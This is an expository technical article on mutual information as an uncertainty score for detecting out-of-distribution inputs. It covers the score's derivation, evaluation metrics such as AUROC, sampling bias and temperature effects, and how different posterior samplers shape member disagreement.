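# Mutual information between sampled predictions as an uncertainty score, and when it fails to detect out-of-distribution inputs

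## Out-of-distribution inputs and the idea of measuring disagreement

Mutual information (MI) is a score for how unsure a classifier is about a given input. It is computed from the predictions of several versions of the same classifier, and it is high when those predictions conflict. Machine-learning researchers commonly interpret a high value as a sign that the classifier lacks knowledge, and many use MI to flag inputs unlike the training data. It often detects such inputs poorly, and in some settings it does worse than random guessing.

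The need for such a flag comes from how classifiers work. Take an image classifier for cats, dogs and horses. For each image the network computes three real numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of a $K$-class network into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

A softmax classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities always add up to one, so even for a photograph of an apple, the classifier divides them among these three classes. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the underlying premise, that no classes exist beyond those in the training data, the closed-set assumption.

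The classifier often gives an input like the apple a confident answer instead of spreading the probability evenly, because the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top class received an average probability of 91%.

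Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The prediction above has an entropy of 0.27 nats, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats.

### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

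In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that OOD has no universal mathematical definition. They count an input as OOD if it is improbable or impossible under the distribution of the data.

Benchmarks for image classifiers mostly define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by their label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats an image as OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class. Valdenegro-Toro uses a broader definition, under which dog breeds missing from the training set are also OOD. Flagging an unfamiliar breed as OOD is therefore an error under the first definition but correct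 under the second.

OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other kinds of objects as near-OOD inputs and images of digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD inputs. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on ensemble-based detection, describes near-OOD images as differing from the training images only in class, and far-OOD images as also differing markedly in visual character, such as style or lighting.

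The division is less principled for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 varied classes, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. This sorting is part of the reason detectors do worse on the "near" datasets.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, collecting more photographs like it will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on 100 dogs and a single cat. It fails on many cats, and adding cat photographs to the training set fixes the problem.

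The entropy of a single network's prediction mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2018) observe in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that a flat prediction could mean either that an ordinary input lies where two classes overlap or that the input is far from all the training data. OOD detection should flag the distant input but not the ambiguous one, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty seems appropriate. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) gives this reason for favouring MI over entropy in OOD detection.

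### Sampling several models

To measure epistemic uncertainty, one has to consider more than one way of explaining the training data. Bayesian inference does this with a distribution over the network's weights $w$. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ then turn the prior into a posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

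The posterior gives more probability than the prior to weights that fit the training labels well, and less to the rest. Each random draw from the posterior is a complete classifier, called a member, and its sampled prediction is the set of class probabilities it gives for an input.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a modern network, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units. Deep ensembles don't use Bayesian methods. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the whole training set. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Malinin and Gales use the same formula for all these methods, averaging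 the sampled predictions however they were produced.

Averaging the members' predictions hides whether they disagree. Suppose ten members all give an image probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, as they might for a blurred photograph. For a second image, five members give cat a probability of 1 and the other five give dog a probability of 1. The averaged prediction and its entropy are the same for both images, but the members disagree only on the second. MI separates the two cases by subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction.

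Malinin and Gales describe the same thing geometrically. With three classes, every possible prediction is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class. Sampled predictions clustered in one corner indicate a confident answer, while a cluster in the middle indicates agreement that the input is ambiguous. Ideally, the predictions for an OOD input are scattered across the triangle.

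### The disagreement assumption

As D'Angelo and Henning state explicitly, that hope depends on the assumption that the models the posterior retains agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD inputs.

There is a decent intuitive case for using disagreement to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Training penalises every member for wrong answers on the training images, which pushes the members towards the same predictions on those images and, if they generalise, on similar ones. No such penalty applies far from the training data, so a member's outputs there depend on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights, which should differ between members.

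For some models, there is good reason to expect more disagreement away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that works directly with functions, in a version where training outputs affect predictions only at nearby inputs. Its uncertainty shrinks around the training points and stays high elsewhere. Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee this in general, since data from one region can settle the choice between hypotheses everywhere. In 2018, Malinin and Gales described ensemble members that agree near the training data and increasingly disagree away from it as an aim, which they said was hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of weights.

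*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), which presents an anomaly detector, treats high disagreement as a sign of too little training data and hence of a likely OOD input. But disagreement can also be high for in-distribution inputs. Ensemble members trained on Valdenegro-Toro's imbalanced dataset, for example, may well disagree about an ordinary cat. A detector also needs OOD inputs to produce disagreement reliably, because it will miss those that don't. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests several such scores on OOD detection but explicitly declines to call any of them universally reliable, which seems the better reading.

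### A score built for another job

The score comes from active learning, where a learner starts with few labels and picks which further examples are worth paying a person to label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues wanted to choose the example whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly requires estimating entropies over a huge parameter space and updating the posterior for every possible label of every candidate example. They noted that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the parameters and the unknown label, and that one can compute it from entropies over the label alone. These entropies are trivial to compute for a two-class problem.

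In this form, the rule picks inputs for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), and the score is still called BALD.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that Houlsby and colleagues meant to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later researchers use mutual information to quantify uncertainty about the label. Detecting OOD inputs is even further from the original purpose. An active learner needs only some good candidates from the top of the ranking, and missing others does little harm, but a detector has to catch nearly all the unfamiliar inputs. Active learning also assumes that a person could assign each candidate to one of the classes, and the photograph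 of the apple belongs to none of them.

Evaluations now include both tasks. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) test them separately in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, and note that OOD detection serves mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Good performance on one task is only weak evidence of good performance on the other.

### Simpler detectors

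The alternatives to MI include scores that need only one trained network. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, with low values suggesting that an input is out-of-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to beat. Another score is the entropy of a single network's prediction, which uses the probabilities of all classes instead of only the largest. High entropy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution.

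The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, works on the logits before the softmax, and higher energy marks an input as more likely to be OOD:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, but their energies are −14.07 and −4.07. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image from a dataset of digits have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

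Other detectors use the network's internal activations, called features. Distance methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the data in each direction. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training features and flag inputs whose features have low density under it.

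### Grading a detector

Each of these scores gives every input a number, and a user flags the inputs whose number is beyond some threshold. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. For a score meant to be high on OOD inputs, the area is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, an interpretation Hendrycks and Gimpel also give. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

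One can work it out by counting pairs. Suppose three in-distribution images have mutual information scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and three out-of-distribution images have scores of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06.

| OOD score | ID scores it exceeds | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0 of 3 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.06 | 0.02, 0.05 | 2 of 3 |

Three of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 3/9, or 0.33. (A tie would count as half a pair.) A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two groups backwards, giving familiar images higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but this helps only if the user knows beforehand that the ranking will be backwards on future inputs, and the direction can change from one OOD dataset to another.

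Only the order of the scores matters, so a score can be misleading as a number and still rank inputs well. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but it usually gave real digits more, and MSP separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90.

The second common measure, FPR@95, does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. Papers differ on which group counts as positive, and this changes what the measure means. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so they report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The earlier version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID inputs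 as positive.

FPR@95 can change greatly depending on which class is treated as positive. Suppose 90 of 100 OOD inputs score above all 100 ID inputs, and the other 10 score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.90. With ID as positive, only those 10 OOD inputs are mistaken for ID, so FPR@95 is 10%. With OOD as positive, detecting 95 of the OOD inputs requires a threshold below every ID score, so FPR@95 is 100%. This pattern can occur when ensemble members agree on a small share of the OOD inputs.

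The same improvement can also look large in FPR@95 and small in AUROC. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919.

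## Computing the mutual-information score

To score one input, a user needs only the class probabilities that each of the $M$ members gives for it. Write $p_{mk}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and $p_m$ for that member's whole prediction. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run all $M$ members on the input and apply the softmax to each member's logits.
2. Average the probabilities class by class: $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mk}$.
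3. Compute the entropy of this average. This is the total entropy, which many papers call predictive entropy.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's own prediction, take the mean of these values (the average entropy), and subtract it from the total entropy.

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, write the score this way for Monte Carlo dropout.

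Here are three cases with two members and two classes, in nats:

| Members' probabilities for class one | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total entropy is the same. Members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 favour opposite classes, as do members that predict 0.6 and 0.4, but MI is about 18 times larger for the first pair. MI is close to zero when members disagree with low confidence.

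A common programming mistake is to average the logits instead of the probabilities. The subtraction then doesn't give mutual information and can even be negative. If two members put the probability of class one at 0.99 and 0.60, the correct MI is 0.143, but averaging the logits gives −0.096. Rounding can also produce tiny negative values when the two entropies are nearly equal, which higher numerical precision helps prevent. Papers also differ in the base of the logarithm. Wimmer and colleagues describe base 2 as typical, which would turn the 0.368 nats in the table into 0.531 bits.

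### Information about what?

The phrase "mutual information between predictions" is misleading. Suppose someone picks one of the $M$ members at random, each with equal chance, and then draws a label from that member's prediction. Call the member $J$ and the label $Y$. A person who doesn't know which member was picked faces the averaged prediction, so the uncertainty about the label is the total entropy. For a person who does know, it is on average the average entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member:

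$$I(Y; J) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid J)$$

If one member gives a class probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, learning which member was picked reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. But two labels drawn separately from two fixed members have zero mutual information, however much the members disagree.

If the members are random draws from the posterior, the choice of member stands in for the network's weights, and the score estimates the mutual information between the label and the weights. Houlsby and colleagues introduced this quantity for active learning. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that treating it as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the prior and the model family are well specified. Even without this assumption, the score measures exactly how far any set of members disagree, but that disagreement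 may not reflect missing knowledge.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) introduced the now-usual interpretation of the subtraction, in which average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and MI measures epistemic uncertainty. The paper dealt with regression, where the output is a number and the entropies have to be estimated from samples. For a classifier, they can be computed directly by summing over the classes.

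In their experiments, MI followed how much the model still had to learn, which isn't the same as how unusual the input was. In a toy problem with uneven noise, MI was high where training data were scarce, while total entropy did not identify those regions. In a second problem, a simulated system on a square, MI was highest in one corner although the data were scarcest in another, because the system behaved in a more complicated way near the first corner and the model needed more data there.

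### The same score as a divergence

A little algebra turns the subtraction into an average distance. Because $\bar p_k$ is the mean of the members' probabilities, the total entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_{mk}\log \bar p_k$$

Subtracting the average entropy, $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log p_{mk}$, leaves

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_{mk}\log\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

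The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives the identity that most papers quote:

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy} + \mathrm{MI}$$

So MI is the mean KL divergence from each member to the average, also called the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, each divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.368$, which matches the table. This form also shows that MI can't be negative and is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

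MI can be positive even when all members favour the same class. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained ten networks to identify cell types. The averaged prediction was right on 99% of cells but had a mean confidence of 75%. They attribute the gap to members that disagreed about cells they all classified correctly. MI includes that kind of disagreement, which a count of how often the members' top classes differ would miss.

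### Upper limits and the saturation argument

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also ask how much the label reveals about which member was picked:

$$I(Y; J) = H(J) - H(J \mid Y) \le \log M$$

The $M$ members are equally likely, so $H(J)$ is $\log M$, and MI can't exceed that. MI also can't exceed the total entropy, which is at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes. MI is therefore at most the smaller of $\log M$ and $\log K$.

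With $M$ members and $K$ classes, the score can't exceed the smaller of $\log M$ and $\log K$. With five members, the limit is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, for either ten or a thousand classes. With a hundred dropout passes and ten classes, it is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. The score reaches $\log M$ only if no two members give probability to the same class. To reach $\log K$, every member must be certain, and the same number of members must predict each class. Five members can't split evenly between two classes, so their maximum is 0.673 nats instead of 0.693.

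An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Smith and Gal point out that if the alteration makes the averaged prediction confident, the total entropy is low, and MI must also be low because it cannot exceed the total entropy.

The $\log M$ limit is the basis of a broader objection. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that it makes the epistemic signal saturate, so that different degrees of shift away from the training data end up with similar scores. Their derivation starts from the averaged probability of a class. This can't be larger than the highest probability that any member gives the class, and it can't be smaller than that highest probability divided by $M$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the classes puts the total entropy in a bracket of width $\log M$:

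$$L \le H(\bar p) \le L + \log M, \qquad L = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \max_m p_{mk}$$

The limit on MI does follow from this, because $L$ is never larger than the average entropy. But the limit compresses differences between MI scores only if the scores get close to it, and the bounds on total entropy don't show that they do. Aldomà and colleagues trained five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers. They found that the total entropy always stayed within the bounds, and took this to confirm that ensemble size tightly constrains the uncertainty values. The bounds hold for any set of predictions, so this finding isn't evidence that MI gets close to its limit.

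Their accuracy figures are more informative. For MI to reach $\log 5$ on an image, no two of the five members can give any probability to the same class, so at most one of them can be right. The networks were about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10. Even if every member were right on all the remaining images, at most 40% of the images could be at the limit, and the realistic share is far smaller. Aldomà and colleagues also report that the house numbers did not have systematically higher MI than the CIFAR-10 images, so there is little reason to think that many of the house numbers were near the limit either.

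Two other experiments also show no sign of saturation. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) used five larger networks and 200 ImageNet classes, again with a limit of 1.61 nats. MI varied much less than average entropy and was low on the OOD images with high average entropy, whereas saturation would have made it high. In another of their tasks, Saran and colleagues applied ten networks trained on human RNA to coronavirus genomes. For the class the members disagreed on most, their probabilities had a median standard deviation of 0.15, and the largest possible value is 0.5.

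Even if MI did saturate at its $\log M$ limit, detection would not necessarily suffer. If every OOD input scored at the limit and every ID input scored below it, the AUROC would be 1, although the scores would not show which OOD inputs were the most unusual. Aldomà and colleagues observed ID and OOD inputs with overlapping MI, which is a problem for a detector, but the $\log M$ limit is a poor explanation for that overlap.

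In practice, mutual information (MI) tends to stay far below its maximum because it is large only when the sampled predictions confidently favor different classes. With two classes, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, but predictions spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 give an MI of only 0.193 nats. This is one source of the objection that MI measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

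### Scores from a handful of members

Training a network takes a lot of computation, so deep ensembles usually have five to ten members. Wimmer and colleagues warn that so few samples will systematically miss some less likely predictions, and that this especially affects the epistemic estimate.

When the members are independent draws from the same distribution, the estimate of MI is too low on average. MI is the total entropy minus the average entropy. The estimate of the average entropy is unbiased for any number of members, but the estimate of the total entropy is too low on average because a few members rarely show the full spread of possible predictions.

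Suppose, as an extreme case, that every member is certain and is equally likely to choose class one or class two. With unlimited members, MI would be 0.693 nats. With two members, the expected score is only 0.347, because they agree half the time and MI is then zero. With five members, the expected score is 0.577. When the members differ only slightly, the expected score is roughly $1 - 1/M$ times the true value, or 80% for five members and 90% for ten. A threshold chosen for a five-member ensemble will therefore flag too many inputs when applied to a ten-member ensemble.

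A shortfall of the same proportion for every input would not change the ranking. Random variation in which members make up the ensemble is what harms it. Saran and colleagues measured this effect on their RNA task, although they ranked inputs by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability instead of by MI. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of inputs the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely.

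| Members used, out of ten | Agreement with the ten-member ranking (tau) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

A tau of 0.90 means that about 95% of pairs are in the same order. The figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the ten members include the ones in the smaller ensemble. Dropout passes take less compute, but each provides less information. Five passes reached a tau of 0.78 against a hundred, and fifty reached 0.91. Adding members or passes only reduces sampling error, so it doesn't help if the method of producing them leaves out plausible models.

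Some models need no sampling for this step. For a two-class Gaussian process, Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that approximates the score from the mean and variance of the model's output.

### Temperature changes the ranking

Many classifiers are overconfident or underconfident, and temperature scaling is a common correction. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities when $T$ is above 1 and sharpens them when $T$ is below 1. This can change MI a lot, even though each member's top class stays the same.

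At a very high temperature every member's prediction becomes nearly uniform, and MI goes to zero. At a very low temperature every member becomes certain of its top class, and MI becomes the entropy of the members' votes. The table follows two inputs between these extremes, with the members' probabilities for class one given at $T = 1$:

| Temperature | MI, members at 0.99 and 0.60 | MI, members at 0.70 and 0.30 |
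|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.022 |

The input whose members agree on class one gets the higher score at temperatures of 1 and 2, but at 0.5 the input whose members favour different classes scores higher. A temperature chosen to make the probabilities accurate can therefore reorder the inputs and raise or lower the AUROC without changing any member's answer. For the members at 0.99 and 0.60, MI rises and then falls as the temperature increases.

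Anyone reporting MI should state the temperature $T$ and use the same value in both terms, dividing each member's logits by $T$ before averaging the predictions. If $T$ is applied only to the averaged prediction, the difference between the two terms is no longer mutual information and can be negative.

### Variance and Fisher information

Some researchers skip entropy and score an input by the variance of the members' probabilities. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) calls this an ad hoc measure, but it is closely related to MI. When the members differ only slightly, expanding the KL divergence around the average gives

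$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for class $k$. For the members at 0.6 and 0.4 this gives 0.020, as in the exact calculation. For those at 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.32 instead of 0.368, since they are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate.

Smith and Gal also derive variance as the leading term of MI, and use this to explain why variance had worked well for detecting adversarial examples. They expand the logarithm around a probability of 1 instead of around the average, so their term lacks the division by $\bar p_k$. With two classes and an average of 0.5 this makes no difference, but near certainty it makes the estimate much too low. For members at 0.99 and 0.95, the exact MI is 0.0075 and the weighted formula gives 0.0069, but the plain sum of variances gives only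 0.0008. The plain sum is too low because shifting an unlikely class's probability from 1% to 5% changes the variance only slightly, even though the change in information is fairly large.

The practical effect of the weighting depends on the data. In the genomics experiments of Saran and colleagues, MI and standard deviation ranked the inputs almost identically, with a tau between 0.85 and 0.98. For numerical outputs, according to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures match loosely when each member's predictive distribution is close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance, but diverge when the distributions have several peaks or heavy tails.

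Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, extend the variance formula to show how MI depends on the amount of training data. For a model with parameters $\theta$ trained on $n$ examples, they prove that

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k(\theta_0)} + o_p(n^{-1}), \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \nabla p_k^{\top}\, \mathcal{I}(\theta_0)^{-1}\, \nabla p_k$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the true parameters, $\nabla p_k$ is the gradient of the probability of class $k$ with respect to the parameters, and the last term of the expansion becomes negligible as $n$ grows. $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a typical training example determines the parameters. Since $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the approximate variance of the predicted probability, this is the same variance formula, but it now shows how the variance depends on the training data.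 Doubling the training set roughly halves MI.

With two classes, the leading term is the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, a result that Jain and Bates credit to MacKay (1992). For a given variance, this term is about 25 times larger at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. Jain and Bates find this sensible because, if the true outcome is nearly certain but the model's prediction still varies, more data should remove most of the uncertainty.

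It would be wrong to conclude that confident predictions generally have high MI. The softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1, so members whose logits vary by a fixed amount vary much less in probability there. In terms of the difference $f$ between the two classes' logits, the same leading term is

$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes certain. An unfamiliar input that pushes every member's logits far in the same direction can get a low score even if the logits themselves vary considerably.

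The expansion also gives a way to estimate MI without a posterior. Jain and Bates refit the model many times with different random weights on the training examples, then put the predictions into the usual entropy formula. They prove that the ratio between this estimate and the Bayesian MI approaches 1 as the training set grows. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies only the randomness of training, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

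The proof also requires that some setting of the parameters gives the true label probabilities, and that the data can identify that setting. The first requirement has no clear meaning for many OOD inputs. For example, a classifier of cats, dogs and horses has no true label probabilities to learn for an apple. The second is hard to meet with neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

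## Choosing how to sample models, and why the samples can be too alike

The choice of sampler, the method that produces the members, matters as much as the MI formula. If the members share most of their weights or have all learned nearly the same function, MI will be low even for an input that none of them can classify properly.

### What each sampler lets vary

A deep ensemble lets every weight vary, so two members can learn different features as well as combine them differently. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch interprets such members as approximate draws from the posterior. Random starting weights spread them out, the randomness of training adds noise, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) acts as a prior. The approximation is loose because nothing ensures that members reach each solution in proportion to its posterior probability.

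In Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, all members use the same trained weights and differ only in which units are off. The user picks the dropout rate and the layers where it applies, and these choices vary a lot between papers. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) used a rate of 0.5 in both hidden layers and 30 passes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a rate of 0.2 and 20 passes, with dropout only in the classification head, the last few layers that turn features into class scores. MC dropout results are hard to interpret without the rate, the layers and the number of passes.

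Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own normal distribution, and training adjusts the mean and variance of each. A member is one random draw of all the weights. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The first term rewards draws that fit the training labels, and the second penalises a distribution $q$ that is far from the prior $p$. The product means each weight varies independently of the others.

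That independence can remove the disagreement a detector relies on. Suppose a model outputs $a x_1 + b x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data. The data then determine $a + b$ but not $a - b$. On an unfamiliar input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the output is $a - b$, so the sampled models should disagree widely. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99, the exact posterior variance of $a - b$ is 2. When the weights are drawn independently, their sum stays accurate only if each weight varies little. The mean-field solution therefore gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so $a - b$ has a variance of 0.02, a hundredth of the exact value.

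The Laplace approximation starts from one network trained in the usual way, with weights $\hat w$, and places a normal distribution around them:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\hat w,\, H^{-1})$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat w$. Members stay close to $\hat w$ in directions where the fit worsens quickly and spread out in directions where it hardly changes. In the two-weight example, this recovers the correct variance of 2. But $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 156 trillion entries for a network with 12.5 million weights, so practitioners simplify $H$ or apply the method to the last layer alone. Anumasa and colleagues did both for a network of about that size. They sampled only the last layer's 3,850 parameters, so all their Laplace members had identical features.

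Dropout, mean-field inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG all sample models near a single solution. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) fitted this distribution to 30 snapshots from the last 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

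Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights by simulating a ball moving over a landscape, where the ball's position represents the weights and the height is the negative log posterior. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error. In the long run, this produces draws from the exact posterior. However, each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, and the ball may take a very long time to move from one region of high posterior probability to another. Even exact posterior draws can agree on unfamiliar inputs, so removing the approximation error does not guarantee useful scores.

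| Sampler | What differs between members | What members have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All weights, after separate training runs | Architecture and training data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One set of trained weights |
| Mean-field inference | Every weight, independently | The solution they surround |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near one solution, often only in the last layer | That solution, and often all the features |
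| HMC | All weights | The prior and the training data |
| Shared-backbone ensemble | Heads, scales or small added matrices | Most of the weights |

### What a shared backbone loses

Training several full networks often takes too much compute for large models, so researchers have built lighter ensembles around one backbone, the part of a network that turns an input into features. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, distinguish partitioning from modulation. Partitioning divides one network into smaller ones. Packed Ensembles, for example, gives each member a slice of the network that shares no weights with the others. Modulation keeps the whole backbone for every member and adds a few member-specific weights. LoRA-Ensemble adds small trainable matrices to each member's attention layers, while FiLM-Ensemble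 gives each member its own normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

Modulation saves storage more than computation. A four-member ensemble by Suteu and Şerban has 24.4 million parameters, compared with 94.8 million for four separate networks of the same type. It needs the same number of arithmetic operations, though, because each member makes its own pass. Attaching several heads to one frozen backbone saves both, since the backbone runs only once.

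The chain rule of mutual information shows what these designs give up. Write $\theta$ for the backbone's weights and $\phi$ for the member-specific ones, and imagine a full ensemble in which both vary. Adding and subtracting $H(Y \mid \theta)$ splits its MI into two parts:

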